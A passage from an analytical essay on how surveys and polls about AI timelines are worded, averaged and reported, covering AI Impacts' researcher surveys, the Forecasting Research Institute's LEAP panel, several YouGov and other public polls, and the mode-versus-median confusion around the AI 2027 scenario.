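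The chain can't be the whole explanation, because the answers are already inconsistent before people name the last job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) splits the 2016 answers by where respondents were undergraduates. Those from North America put HLMI 74 years away and the automation of AI researchers 124 years away, although HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does. Those from Asia gave 30 and 109 years. They also put the automation of all jobs 104 years away, five years before the automation of AI researchers alone. Few people answered the questions about jobs in 2016, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both groups put the automation of AI researchers much later than HLMI.

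The most likely explanation is therefore that people think differently about jobs and tasks. "Task" suggests something limited with a clear result, such as translating a page. "Job" also brings to mind responsibility, unexpected problems and dealing with other people. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they imagined a job but not when they imagined a task. The three published survey rounds can't confirm any of this. A proper test would drop the preceding questions for some of the people who date FAOL, and ask some of those who date HLMI to name the hardest task before giving a date.

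Most people who hear about the survey hear only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Six gave a figure only for HLMI, one gave figures for both HLMI and FAOL, and the other 13 gave neither. He argues that publishing two results makes it easier for writers to choose the one that suits them.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats should give the same result, since answers to both are points on the same curve. But people's answers in the fixed-years format imply much later dates. In 2023, the group's median date for HLMI was 2057 in the fixed-years format and 2040 in the fixed-probabilities format.

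The individual answers follow the same pattern. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40, twice as far away in both cases. The effect also appears for ordinary jobs. The median researcher in the fixed-years format gave retail salespeople a 50% chance of being automated by 2043, but only about 15% of those given the fixed-probabilities format put the 50% date that late.

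Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the effect in a separate survey of 296 researchers, mostly from late 2019. Respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format gave timelines 57% shorter, which would reduce 40 years to 17. When the team analysed the question format together with respondents' backgrounds and other features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted the date.

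Nobody knows why this happens, but each format could plausibly bias the answers in a particular direction. The fixed-years format starts with a date only ten years away, and someone who gives a low probability for that date may not raise the probabilities for later dates enough. The fixed-probabilities format asks for the year in which the event becomes 90% likely, which suggests that it will happen eventually. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years.

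It is also unclear which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight, so their published date of 2047 falls between 2040 and 2057. Using only one format would have produced a quite different date.

The fixed-years format is also weak for distant events, because its questions about FAOL stopped at 50 years ahead, when the median answer was still only 10%. The published median for FAOL is 93 years ahead, so for half of the respondents that estimate depends on extending a curve far past their last answer.

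These effects make it risky to compare surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reported a 50% chance of their event by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. The later date makes sense because HLMI is the harder milestone. But Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, which could produce a difference of that size even if both surveys had defined the milestone the same way.

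Zhang and colleagues also changed the event, asking most people when machines would collectively be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median answer was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 they calculated for HLMI from the 2016 answers. They interpret this as a sign that opinion was stable. But the new event is easier than HLMI and should come earlier, so either researchers had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the details of the definition. The 49 people who answered the old HLMI question in both years moved from 2062 to 2076, which favours growing pessimism, but the group was so small that the change could be chance.

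### How the averaging changes the result

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the results depend on the processing, and found that the choice of curve hardly matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three answers exactly, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Even so, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that matched every answer, the group's curve barely moved.

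How the forecasts are combined matters much more. Suppose that five researchers give FAOL chances of 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 90% by 2060. Their mean is about 20%, but their median is 2%. If they give 20%, 95%, 99%, 100% and 100% by 2300, the mean is 83% and the median is 99%. The mean therefore makes an event look more likely in the near future and less likely in the distant future than the median does, because a few extreme forecasts pull it towards them.

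The real answers about FAOL are similar. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The published median of 2116 is roughly the year when the average of the two groups passes 50%, and many people in either group would reject it as a forecast. Yet when AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

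Adamczewski prefers the median. He also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, because he regards them as two versions of one question. The table compares his result with that of the original method. He recalculates the FAOL median as 2110, slightly earlier than the published figure.

| Question and method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
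| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same data can thus support a 50% year of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence in pooling. His best argument for pooling is that the original researchers already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. But those two formats concern the same event. If people who read about jobs imagined a different event from people who read about tasks, the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither event.

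For HLMI alone, the middle of the curve seems less sensitive to the method than the ends. When Zhang and colleagues combined people's forecasts by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's gamma curve, the 2016 result moved only from 2061 to 2058. Adamczewski recommends giving the 20% and 80% years instead of a single year. He suggests writing that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but think it will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Mandel and Irwin's experiment supports this format, because readers understood such words better with numbers beside them.

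### When experts answer in words

Some surveys record likelihoods in words instead of numbers. In a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

We can safely conclude that about three quarters of the respondents thought this route would probably fail, because people rarely use "unlikely" for anything above 50%. It is much less clear how strongly they doubted it. In Kucharski's quiz, most people put "unlikely" somewhere between 5% and 30%. If the 76% all meant a 19% chance of success, the quiz average, and the other respondents averaged 60%, the whole group's average would be 29%. If the 76% meant 5% and the others averaged 50%, it would be 16%. Both averages fit the published result, but a planner might treat them quite differently.

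AI Impacts avoids part of this problem by defining the probability words in its own multiple-choice questions as percentage ranges. It defines "unlikely" as 10–40%, so a respondent could choose it for a chance twice as high as the average person in the quiz takes the word to mean.

The question is also about whether one method will work, not when AGI will arrive. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a better method next year, and AGI to follow by 2030, should answer "very unlikely", and so should one who thinks no machine will ever match a person. The result therefore doesn't support a headline such as "Most AI researchers think AGI is unlikely". It also doesn't conflict with the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2047, using any method.

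It would be hard to judge afterwards whether scaling up current approaches had produced AGI, because both "AGI" and "current approaches" are ambiguous. "Current approaches" meant something different in early 2025 from what it means now, since AI companies have changed how they train their models while also making them bigger. If one of these systems met somebody's definition of AGI, people who had answered "very unlikely" could reasonably say that scaling alone had not produced it.

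### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts questionnaire. They also wrote explanations of their forecasts, which probably discourages careless answers.

In its eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would agree if they did so by then. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume agreement before 2100, they are earlier than the dates the same people would give without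 that assumption.

The experts' date of 2050 is close to the 2047 that AI Impacts found for HLMI, but this is partly a coincidence. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so it should be met earlier, and progress since 2023 should also have brought the date forward. Waiting for the panel to agree could push the date back.

LEAP relies on agreement because nobody could test a machine against professionals in every occupation that its definition covers. A vote is easy to hold and gives a definite answer, so the organisers can resolve the question and reward accurate forecasts. The drawback is that panelists have to forecast both how good AI will be and how strictly their colleagues will judge it. An expert who says 2050 may expect the machine to exist in 2042 and colleagues to take another eight years to agree that it meets the definition.

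Question wording would hardly matter for a clear event. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a volcano. Practically all volcanologists will agree on whether it has erupted. But experts can look at the same AI system and disagree.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

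That post was about another LEAP question, from the panel's first wave in 2025. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, reported the first figure as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

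The question had not asked for a chance. A panelist who answers it sensibly works out something like this:

expected share for "rapid" = sum over possible futures of (chance of that future × share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in it)

Two panelists with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One may think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another may be sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous enough that 23% of the panel chooses "rapid". Both answer 23%, but the second panelist sees no chance of a future that most of the panel would call rapid.

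The post compares the mistake to misreading an election forecast. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning, and you can't tell which from the vote share alone.

One of the LEAP report's authors defended the choice of question in the comments, noting that asking people to predict what others will say is an established technique and that it allowed the organisers to offer rewards for accuracy. The author also thought the result could still count as a probability if the report described it as the chance that a scenario would "best match" reality. This is partly right, because the expected share equals the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. But that is a forecast of one person's opinion, and few readers would understand "a 23% chance of rapid progress" that way.

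In December 2025 the institute corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is clumsier, but it describes what the question asked. The eighth-wave question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

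The post also objected that the slow scenario is rather ambitious, and that people could come to treat it as the minimum. It includes AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots that load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less progress than that had no better option than "slow". The report's author replied that panelists understood "best match" to include slower futures, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagreed so much about what AI could do in 2025, some of their disagreement about 2030 is presumably of the same kind.

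### Which comparisons hold up

The surveys are most useful for comparing answers to a question whose wording has stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the median year for HLMI came forward by 13 years and the median for FAOL by 48. The wording was the same in both years, so it can't explain the change. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

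The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the data can't establish whether opinion really moved by 13 years or by 48. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Across the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both rounds, the median year moved earlier by an average of one year, though it moved later for 11 of them.

Asking the same people the same question again is better still, because neither new wording nor new participants can cause a change in the answers. LEAP did this when it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would score on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were small, and 11% of those who answered both times lowered their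 forecast by more than a point.

Comparisons between different questions are much weaker. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted that much, but asking what would make people optimistic is different from asking what they favour, and the change in question could also have changed the result.

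Forecasts can be wrong even when the wording of the question stays the same. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. For example, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the test's problems.

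## What polls of the public can and cannot show

Pollsters usually ask the public about human-level AI in a single sentence. They rarely define the event, often leave out the date, and have people choose from a few verbal likelihoods instead of giving a number. The results can seem contradictory even within one poll. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for the news site Yahoo. It asked them how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025, question 54).

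| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do "any intellectual task a human can" | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
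| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

### The people who agreed with both

Most respondents thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and most thought it likely that AI will do any intellectual task a human can. These can't be two separate groups of people. At least a quarter of the sample must have called both predictions likely:

smallest possible overlap = 61% + 64% − 100% = 25%

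Even if all 39% who doubted the "never surpass" prediction were among the 64% who expected AI to do any intellectual task, the other 25% must have called both likely. By the same calculation, at least 24% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too advanced to control. Each overlap could be as large as 61%. However, nobody may have called all three predictions likely, because 61, 64 and 63 add up to less than 200.

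People who called two of them likely have not necessarily contradicted themselves. An AI could do every intellectual task that people can without doing any of them better than the best people. Some respondents may also think that intelligence is more than doing tasks. In a poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 83% of Americans agreed with a statement, adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Someone with that view could expect AI to do all office work and still say it will never surpass human intelligence.

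Loss of control is harder to explain this way, because the predicted cause is AI's intellectual advance. But people also lose control of things less intelligent than they are, such as computer viruses, and a million copies of an AI no smarter than a person might be very hard to stop.

"Somewhat likely" may also mean less than 50%. Suppose someone gives AI a 55% chance of surpassing human intelligence one day and a 45% chance of never doing so. Her beliefs are coherent, but with only four answers to choose from, she could reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely". The whole 25% overlap could consist of people like her. Only 22% called "never surpass" very likely, and only 22% called "any intellectual task" very likely, so it is possible that nobody was confident of both.

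The lack of a date adds to the confusion. No future event could show that AI will *never* surpass human intelligence, so some respondents presumably read "never" as "not in my lifetime". On that reading, someone who expects AI to stay behind people for fifty years and overtake them in the next century could rate both "never surpass" and "too advanced to control" as likely.

The "never surpass" prediction also combines two claims, that AI will keep improving and that it will never surpass human intelligence. A respondent who is sure of the first claim might agree for that reason alone. Respondents should call the prediction unlikely if they think AI has stopped improving or if they expect it to overtake everybody. We therefore can't infer from the 39% who called it unlikely how many people expect AI to surpass human intelligence.

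Some of the overlap probably comes from people with no real opinion. Yahoo/YouGov did not offer "not sure" for this question, although about 18% of Americans choose it when YouGov asks directly whether AI will become more intelligent than people. If 18% of the sample had no opinion and picked "somewhat likely" both times, they would account for 18 of the 25 points of overlap, leaving 7 to explain. Some people also tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. A majority called each of the five predictions likely, including the cure for cancer and the end of humanity, and respondents called three of the five likely on average.

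Without the individual answers, we cannot tell how much each of these explanations contributes. But together they could easily account for the whole overlap, so the poll is poor evidence that a quarter of Americans hold contradictory beliefs about AI. It is also poor evidence that 61% of Americans expect people to stay ahead of AI for good.

### How "total likely" becomes a headline

The "total likely" column adds "very likely" to "somewhat likely", so a hesitant answer can end up as a confident headline. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) based its headline on the 53% in the table's last row, but nearly two thirds of that 53% had chosen "somewhat likely". Someone who saw a 30% chance that AI would destroy humanity might well choose those words, since 30% is a huge risk of something so terrible, but she would still think it probably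 won't happen.

Only the headline dropped the qualification. The article itself reported that 61% called "never surpass" "somewhat or very likely". The word "most" was also doubtful, because the survey's margin of error was 3.1 points and the true share could have been about half.

Two thirds of respondents gave one of the two middle answers, "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", about the end of humanity. The merged columns put these people on opposite sides, though their opinions may hardly differ. Merging the rest of the table the same way could produce headlines that most Americans think AI will never surpass human intelligence and that most think it will match people at everything, both as accurate as the one about the end of humanity.

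The share of people who expect AI to do any intellectual task is not the probability they assign to it. The 64% who expect it could all think the chance is 51%, or all think it is 95%.

### Small changes to the question

YouGov has also asked Americans how likely it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people". People could answer that AI already is more intelligent, or that they weren't sure. The table combines results from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026), each with about 1,100 respondents.

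| Answer | March 2024 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 18% | 17% | 19% |

In March 2025, 24% of people polled thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people, and in spring 2026 27% did. In a poll between those two, the same company found that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Opinion can hardly have swung that far and back in a year. The middle poll had no "not sure" option, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who was unsure in spring 2026 had chosen "unlikely" instead, the total would have been only 46%. At least 15 of the 61 points therefore probably came from people who, asked directly, would have said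 that AI was likely to overtake people or already had.

Quoting the result without the "already is" answers can mislead. YouGov accurately reported that in 2024, 44% of Americans thought AI was likely to overtake people and 14% thought it already had. A reader who saw only the 44% would conclude that most Americans don't expect AI to overtake people, but 58% either expected it or thought it had happened.

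The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) offered different answer options in an April 2023 poll. It estimated that 67% of American adults thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to become more intelligent than people, and that 40% thought it "highly likely" or more. YouGov's figure of 58% is lower, but its total includes people who were unsure. Among those who gave YouGov an opinion in 2024, 72% said that AI would probably overtake people or already had. Direct questions with similar wording therefore gave fairly similar results, and the outlier was the question that asked people to rate a statement containing "never".

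A date can change the answers much more. When Rethink Priorities asked the same people how likely AI was to cause human extinction, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. An earlier YouGov poll gave no date, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. The two organisations offered different answer options, so the date may not explain all of that gap, but it is the obvious difference between Rethink Priorities' own two figures.

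In December 2025, Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job* (2025) asked 1,324 American adults how likely it was that AI would do most jobs in America 25 years from now. This question gave a date and an event that is easier to picture than "surpassing human intelligence". Of those polled, 64% said it was likely, including 27% who said "very likely". An earlier Rasmussen Reports poll, *Could a Robot Do Your Job?*, asked about "robots or computers" instead of AI, and 67% said it was likely, with the same 27% saying "very likely". Changing the name of the technology seems to have made little difference.

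The same 2025 poll found that only 23% thought AI could do their own job. If respondents were thinking of current AI, this is consistent with expecting AI to do most jobs by 2050. If they were thinking of AI in 2050, many of them must be wrong about either their own job or other people's.

The research company Public First also asked about a specific date, and found that 55% of Americans expected AI to have "a human level of intelligence" before 2040, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier. The date makes this result more useful than the answers about "some point in the future", though "a human level of intelligence" is no better defined than "surpass human intelligence".

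### A poll with a definition and numbers

The public can also answer the kind of question that AI Impacts puts to researchers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, put one to 2,000 Americans in 2018. *High-level machine intelligence* describes an event that shares its name with AI Impacts' HLMI but is easier to achieve. Machines must do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task, ignoring tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service. Respondents gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years.

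The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ran from 30% to 70%. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers in the same way as the researchers', the median year was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers.

The question format can't explain this 35-year gap. Zhang and Dafoe used fixed years, the format that led researchers to give later dates, and the public still gave much earlier dates than researchers did. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, but they also gave the event a 50% chance by 2028.

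The difference in definitions is a more plausible explanation, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted it, partly because they thought the gap was too big to come from the difference between the two levels of machine intelligence. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the surveyed researchers put the full automation of labor (FAOL) about seventy years after HLMI, although the two events hardly differ. Wording can evidently move forecasts by that much.

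Their other reason was a pilot survey in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They defined human-level AI as computer systems that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". The median answers were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, again much more optimistic than the researchers' forecasts.

Zhang and Dafoe present the pilot as a test of the researchers' definition, but the wording they quote describes a far easier event than HLMI, since an average person can't do every job. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the public would have given early dates for HLMI, though two quite different definitions did produce similar answers. Being as capable as an average person should be no harder than beating the median person at almost every task, so the pilot's probabilities should have been at least as high. They were 5 to 10 points lower,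 perhaps because the pilot used a different group of people.

This is evidence that definitions don't explain every disagreement about AI, but it fits two explanations. The public may have expected faster progress than researchers did, whichever event the question described. Or people may have skimmed the definition and answered from a general impression of how fast AI was moving. In the second case, readers can see from a careful definition what the question was about, but they can't be sure that respondents were thinking about it.

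The gap between the public and experts also depends on what the question is about. On the concrete milestones that LEAP covers, its public sample has mostly expected slower progress than its experts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### What repeated polls measure well

Polls are much better at measuring attitudes than at forecasting. As in the surveys of researchers, vague wording does less harm when it stays the same. In 2024 and 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked people around the world whether AI would replace their job within five years. Stanford HAI reports that in both years 11% said this was "very likely" and 56% said it was not likely. Whatever people mean by "very likely", they seem to have meant much the same thing a year later. If the share answering "very likely" jumped to 20% next year, people's beliefs would almost certainly have changed.

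In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. YouGov found that the share who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" was 41% in both 2024 and 2025, then rose to 48% in 2026. These figures would be useful to a politician deciding how to vote on an AI bill. The vagueness of "regulated" wouldn't matter much, because voters will react to the bill with the same vague idea in mind.

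The trend in answers to YouGov's question about intelligence is harder to interpret. The share who said AI was already more intelligent than people fell from 14% to 10% over two years in which AI became far more capable. The fall is small and could partly be chance, but the share clearly didn't rise as AI improved. Perhaps people who have come to dislike AI are less willing to call it intelligent.

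Polls measure trends in attitudes more reliably than absolute levels. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth University had found 9% about three months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities suggests that this description may have made people imagine something more threatening. Monmouth also offered fewer answer options, so the description may not be the only cause of the gap.

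Some results do hold up when the question is reworded. When YouGov asked about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 58–61% supported it, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities used a question that gave arguments on both sides and named fewer supporters of the pause, and still found 51% in favour and 25% against. But it warned that many people had probably never thought about these questions before, and that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot.

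### Asking about one task at a time

Pollsters can avoid much of the vagueness by asking about particular tasks. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compares with people who do a task professionally, now and in a decade. Each respondent saw a random 15 of 22 tasks. The table covers eight of the tasks and shows how many respondents thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

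| Task | Better now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

This question states the task, the human standard and the date, so a reader can tell what the answers refer to. The answers are also cautious. There was no task at which a majority expected AI to be better than professionals in ten years, and only five at which a majority expected it to be at least as good. Yet in the same survey 54% said that AI already was more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. These results are compatible, because "eventually" could mean well beyond ten years. But someone who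 read only the 54% figure might think the public expects machines to take over most skilled work soon, which the answers about tasks don't support.

Questions about specific tasks also show where opinion is changing. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, from August 2025, includes ten of the same tasks. Between then and spring 2026, the share who thought AI was better than professionals rose from 42% to 47% for translation and from 29% to 34% for software, but it barely moved for research, driving or therapy. Gallup found a similar pattern between 2023 and 2026, when the share of Americans who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of these people moved to "about the same" rather than "better". A single question about intelligence would not have shown these changes or the differences between tasks.

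Such questions still measure what people think AI can do, which may differ from what it can do. Few respondents have watched an AI diagnose a patient, and even fewer could judge whether it did so better than a doctor. The answers also depend on how people see the professionals they compare AI with.

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various kinds of people. 33% said it was better than the average person and 29% said worse. For the average college professor, the figures were 30% and 29%, so a much higher human standard barely changed the result. Answers varied more with the kind of thinking. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said worse, while for questions that need creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse.

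AI led the average person by only 4 points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, even though most American adults lean towards one of these parties. Respondents rated the other party's members especially low, so their answers partly measured what they thought of their political opponents.

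## How a range of dates becomes one year and the word "likely"

A forecaster who has a probability for every year is still usually quoted for a single year. That year depends on how she, or the person quoting her, summarizes the probabilities. Here is what Clara, an imaginary forecaster, believes in December 2026 about a carefully defined form of human-level AI.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
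|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% | 85% |
| 2061–2100 | 8% | 93% |
| Never | 7% | – |

Clara's modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. Her median year is 2030, because the running total passes 50% in August of that year. Her mean year, the average of all the years weighted by their chances, is undefined because "never" is not a year. If she ignores "never", the mean is about 2037. If she enters "never" as 100 million years, as AI Impacts does in its survey, the event is on average about seven million years away. The median stays at 2030 whatever number stands for "never", which is a good reason to prefer it. Only someone who gave "never" at least a 50% chance would have no median year.

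The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution of possible dates is lopsided. Human-level AI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive any number of years from now. Suppose the chance of arrival were 20% in every year that it hadn't already happened. The chances for the coming years would be 20%, 16%, 12.8% and so on, so next year would always be the most likely year, or mode. Every December, a forecaster with those beliefs could give next year as her mode, while her median stayed a little over three years away.

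The "most likely" year may not be "likely". Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is wrong. The same happens in real forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how important AI would be by 2040, they gave "technology of the century" an average chance of 35%, more than any other level. They also gave 35% to the two higher levels combined.

The mode is also sensitive to small changes in a forecast. If Clara moved three percentage points from 2027 to 2028, her modal year would change to 2028 but her median would stay the same. Something like this seems to have happened with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that his modal year had gone from 2027 to 2028, while his chance of TED-AI (AI that matches top experts) by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%.

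### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and wanted to be concrete, although that meant depicting one of many possible futures. Many readers took the year in the title for the group's median estimate or for a confident prediction.

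The year in *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would go more slowly in about 80% of possible futures. Clara's 2027 is in the same position.

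The authors clarified the scenario's own page only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They added that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were "somewhat longer", a phrase they linked to a tutorial on lopsided histograms. "Somewhat" is itself vague, since it meant about one year for Kokotajlo and four for Eli Lifland, whose median was 2031.

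The authors had stressed their uncertainty elsewhere in the scenario, so careful readers had a fair chance of getting it right. But few people who hear a title go on to read the notes. A detailed story also has to choose one option at every step, even when no option is probable. Lifland made this point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), when discussing the story's guess at what goals the AIs would have. He recalled the authors giving that guess perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and said that "anything you say individually will be unlikely".

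### Retreats and reversals

Once readers had mistaken the mode for the median, every later update looked like a bigger change than it was. When the project released a new model with later dates in December 2025, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc, the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sorted the mistakes into three kinds. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's output. Some attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

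The right comparison is between medians for the same event, so the table gives the two men's medians for TED-AI, which the project treats as AGI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
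| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast but wrong about the size of the delay. He delayed it by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Measuring from the modal year instead gives a delay of three and a half years, and measuring from the modal year to Lifland's median, as though one person held both beliefs, gives seven and a half.

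The project records Kokotajlo's median as 2070 in 2018 and 2030 in November 2020, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2018 figure is a guess worked back from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2020 figure is for a different event, a "point of no return".

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project subtitled its update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November the dates moved much closer, under a title that put the intelligence explosion in 2027 "After All". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 headlined its report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), meaning that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his story (改口). Kokotajlo had changed his mind, since in August he had given the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can replace a company's whole human research staff, a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

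His November forecast was considerably stronger than his April 2025 forecast, though both named 2027. In April 2025 he considered 2027 the most likely year but thought the intelligence explosion would probably come later. In November he and his co-authors thought that SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

### What "will likely arrive" conveys

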